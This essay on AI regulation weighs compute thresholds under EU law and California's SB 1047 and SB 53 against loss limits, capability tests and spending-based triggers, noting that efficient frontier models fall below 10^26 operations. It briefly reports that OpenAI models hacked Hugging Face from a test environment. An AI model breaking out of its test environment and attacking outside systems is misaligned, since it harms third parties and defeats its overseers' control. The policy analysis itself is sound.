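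Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, thought the thresholds were likely to fail. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and fine-tuning let small models outperform large ones, and a model can also improve by using more compute when it answers a question, which a threshold on training compute doesn't count. She suggested adjusting the thresholds as the field changes and combining compute with other measures of risk.

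One of Hooker's examples was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion weights that much smaller models soon outperformed, including the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. Falcon had more than 22 times as many weights as Llama but used only about five times as much compute by the 6ND formula (3.8 × 10^24 operations against 7.2 × 10^23), because Meta trained Llama on 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion.

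The filter that Heim and Koessler defended works even if a good small model beats a bad large one, as long as the most capable models are all above the threshold. In this example, both models were below the EU's threshold, and few people thought either could cause a catastrophe. The filter fails when developers can build a frontier model with less compute than the threshold.

### Frontier models below 10^26

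Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 research on scaling, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, although he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

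Counting later training doesn't bring these models back into scope. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter in the same thread guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10^26. If even one did, Anthropic is a frontier developer under California law, and its revenue puts it in the group with the heaviest duties.

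That status does little about the smaller models, because SB 53 ties its main duties to frontier models. A developer must publish a report when it releases a frontier model. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, the confidential risk summaries that large developers send the state likewise cover internal use of their "frontier models". A Claude model that took 6 × 10^25 operations would fall outside these duties even if it were more capable than most models inside them. Anthropic voluntarily publishes detailed safety reports on its major models, but California couldn't require one for this model.

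Even a company with billions in revenue would have no duties under SB 53 if it kept every model at 9 × 10^25 operations, because the revenue test applies only to companies that have already met the compute test.

Kaplan also says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. This weakens the claim that outsiders can verify compute, at least without access to records from the company or its cloud provider. It also casts some doubt on counts of covered models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in June 2025 that more than 30 models had passed the EU's threshold, but it had to infer many of the figures.

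Kaplan's disclosure shows the opposite error from the one Ball and Ramakrishnan expected. A single compute threshold can lead to both errors, because cheaper computing brings ordinary models above it while better algorithms let highly capable models stay below it.

California could lower its threshold to 10^25, which would probably cover many of the models it misses. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a tenfold reduction takes log2(10) × 8, or about 27 months. Lowering the threshold would therefore delay the problem by a little over two years, or less if algorithms now improve faster. Hooker's idea of a threshold that moves with the field wouldn't help much if it still ranked models by compute, since an efficient model would rank low.

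Pretraining loss, the main subject of Kaplan's article, is another technical measure that might age better. It measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies commit not to pass agreed levels of loss until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Researchers often convert loss L into perplexity, e^L. At a loss of 2.0, a model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens, and at 1.9 the number falls to 6.7.

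Better algorithms reduce a model's loss as well as the compute it needs, so an efficient model couldn't avoid a loss threshold the way it can avoid a threshold of 10^26 operations. But loss doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning, including much of its skill at coding and science. Developers would also have to measure loss on the same text for their figures to be comparable. Kaplan himself thinks a limit based on loss has drawbacks that other measures would need to make up for.

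### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom objected to SB 1047's trigger for a different reason. In his veto message, he wrote that the bill ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, yet would have imposed strict standards on even a large model's most basic functions. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

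The warning about smaller models looks more justified now than it did then, though Kaplan's examples are general-purpose models rather than specialised ones. Newsom still signed SB 53 a year later, which kept the same 10^26 threshold but imposed much lighter duties. That suggests he could accept a compute trigger when the duties attached to it were lighter.

His complaint about settings is right for everyday harms. A model that summarises meeting notes doesn't need a plan for preventing mass casualties, and a bank that uses the same model to refuse loans needs different safeguards. But SB 1047 was aimed at disasters, and a developer's intended setting is a poor predictor of those. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face from a test environment, which nobody would have listed as a high-risk setting.

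SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the hack either. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold. The reason may have had nothing to do with compute, because the law's definition of a reportable incident mostly requires death, injury or a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that only exposes data can therefore go unreported even if the law covers both the model and its developer. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the first one. Its stricter duties might have helped with the hack, but its compute threshold would have missed the same efficient models.

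OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to extend it to frontier models still in training or evaluation. Constantin reports that developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. The law would still use a technical test to determine which models it covers, but what developers must watch for would depend on consequences.

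Newsom has since gone further in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), which recommends state standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and power to order an emergency shutdown. Testing during training can't depend on the setting in which somebody later uses the model. If the standards applied to every AI company, the state wouldn't need a compute threshold for them, but it would still need to decide which companies have to pay for independent testers.

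### Testing what a model can do

Regulators could instead test whether a model is capable of serious harm. This trigger is based on potential consequences, but regulators wouldn't need to know how a model will be used or assume that dangerous models take a lot of compute. For example, a Claude model trained with little compute would be covered if tests showed that it could help people attack computer networks.

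Some developers already make decisions this way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how they specify dangerous capabilities in advance, such as the ability to help people with basic training create biological weapons. To test for this ability, evaluators might ask novices to simulate the key steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how many succeed.

These experiments need many participants to give a clear answer. Suppose two of 20 novices succeed alone and five of another 20 succeed with the model. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time. To reliably detect a true rise from 10% to 25%, evaluators would need about 100 people in each group. A developer could hardly repeat an experiment that size for every dangerous capability of every new version.

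Tests can also miss abilities. Evaluators may not find the instructions that get the best work out of a model, and a developer that wants to avoid extra duties has little reason to keep trying. German banks' lower estimates of default risk illustrate the risk of letting a company's own measurements determine its duties. Some of the most important abilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports this for the skills that models need to speed up AI research.

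The larger problem is that a full test requires a trained model, so it can't trigger oversight of the training run or the security around it. Developers can test partly trained models, but somebody must first decide which training runs are worth interrupting. Testing is also a large part of the review that a trigger is supposed to reserve for certain models. Capability tests therefore work better for setting developers' duties for a model than for selecting models for review, much as Heim and Koessler proposed. However, the first filter must now be something better than a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

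### Covering the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base that filter on a company's spending on AI research, and the company's duties would cover its work as a whole, including how it tests models internally and protects them from theft. They argue that many of the risks come from these activities rather than from the properties of a single finished model.

This approach deals directly with Anthropic's efficient models, because a company's research budget doesn't fall below the threshold when its researchers find a better algorithm. The company is also in scope before it trains its next model. Auditors already examine company accounts, so spending is easier to check than the number of operations in a training run. A company would have to split itself up or hide spending to escape, and a law can counter splitting by counting affiliates together, as California already does for revenue.

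Spending is a better test than revenue for this purpose. A new laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no revenue could train a frontier model and still avoid the heaviest duties in California and New York. A Michigan proposal, House Bill 4668, uses spending instead. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the bill has no compute threshold and would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model.

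A spending trigger would also cover companies that spend heavily on harmless research, such as work on film recommendations. Keeping the initial duties light would limit the burden on these companies, and capability tests could then exempt them from the heavier duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach also requires a definition of AI research, which companies could dispute as they dispute the definition of a model. But misclassifying a few projects would rarely change whether a company far above the threshold is covered.

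A start-up that fine-tunes a published model falls below thresholds for company size, spending and training compute, yet it could remove the safeguards from a model as capable as the original developer's. Lowering the thresholds enough to include it would also bring in thousands of harmless projects. The last practical opportunity for oversight is before the original developer publishes the weights, when testers can still try to remove the safeguards as part of a capability test.
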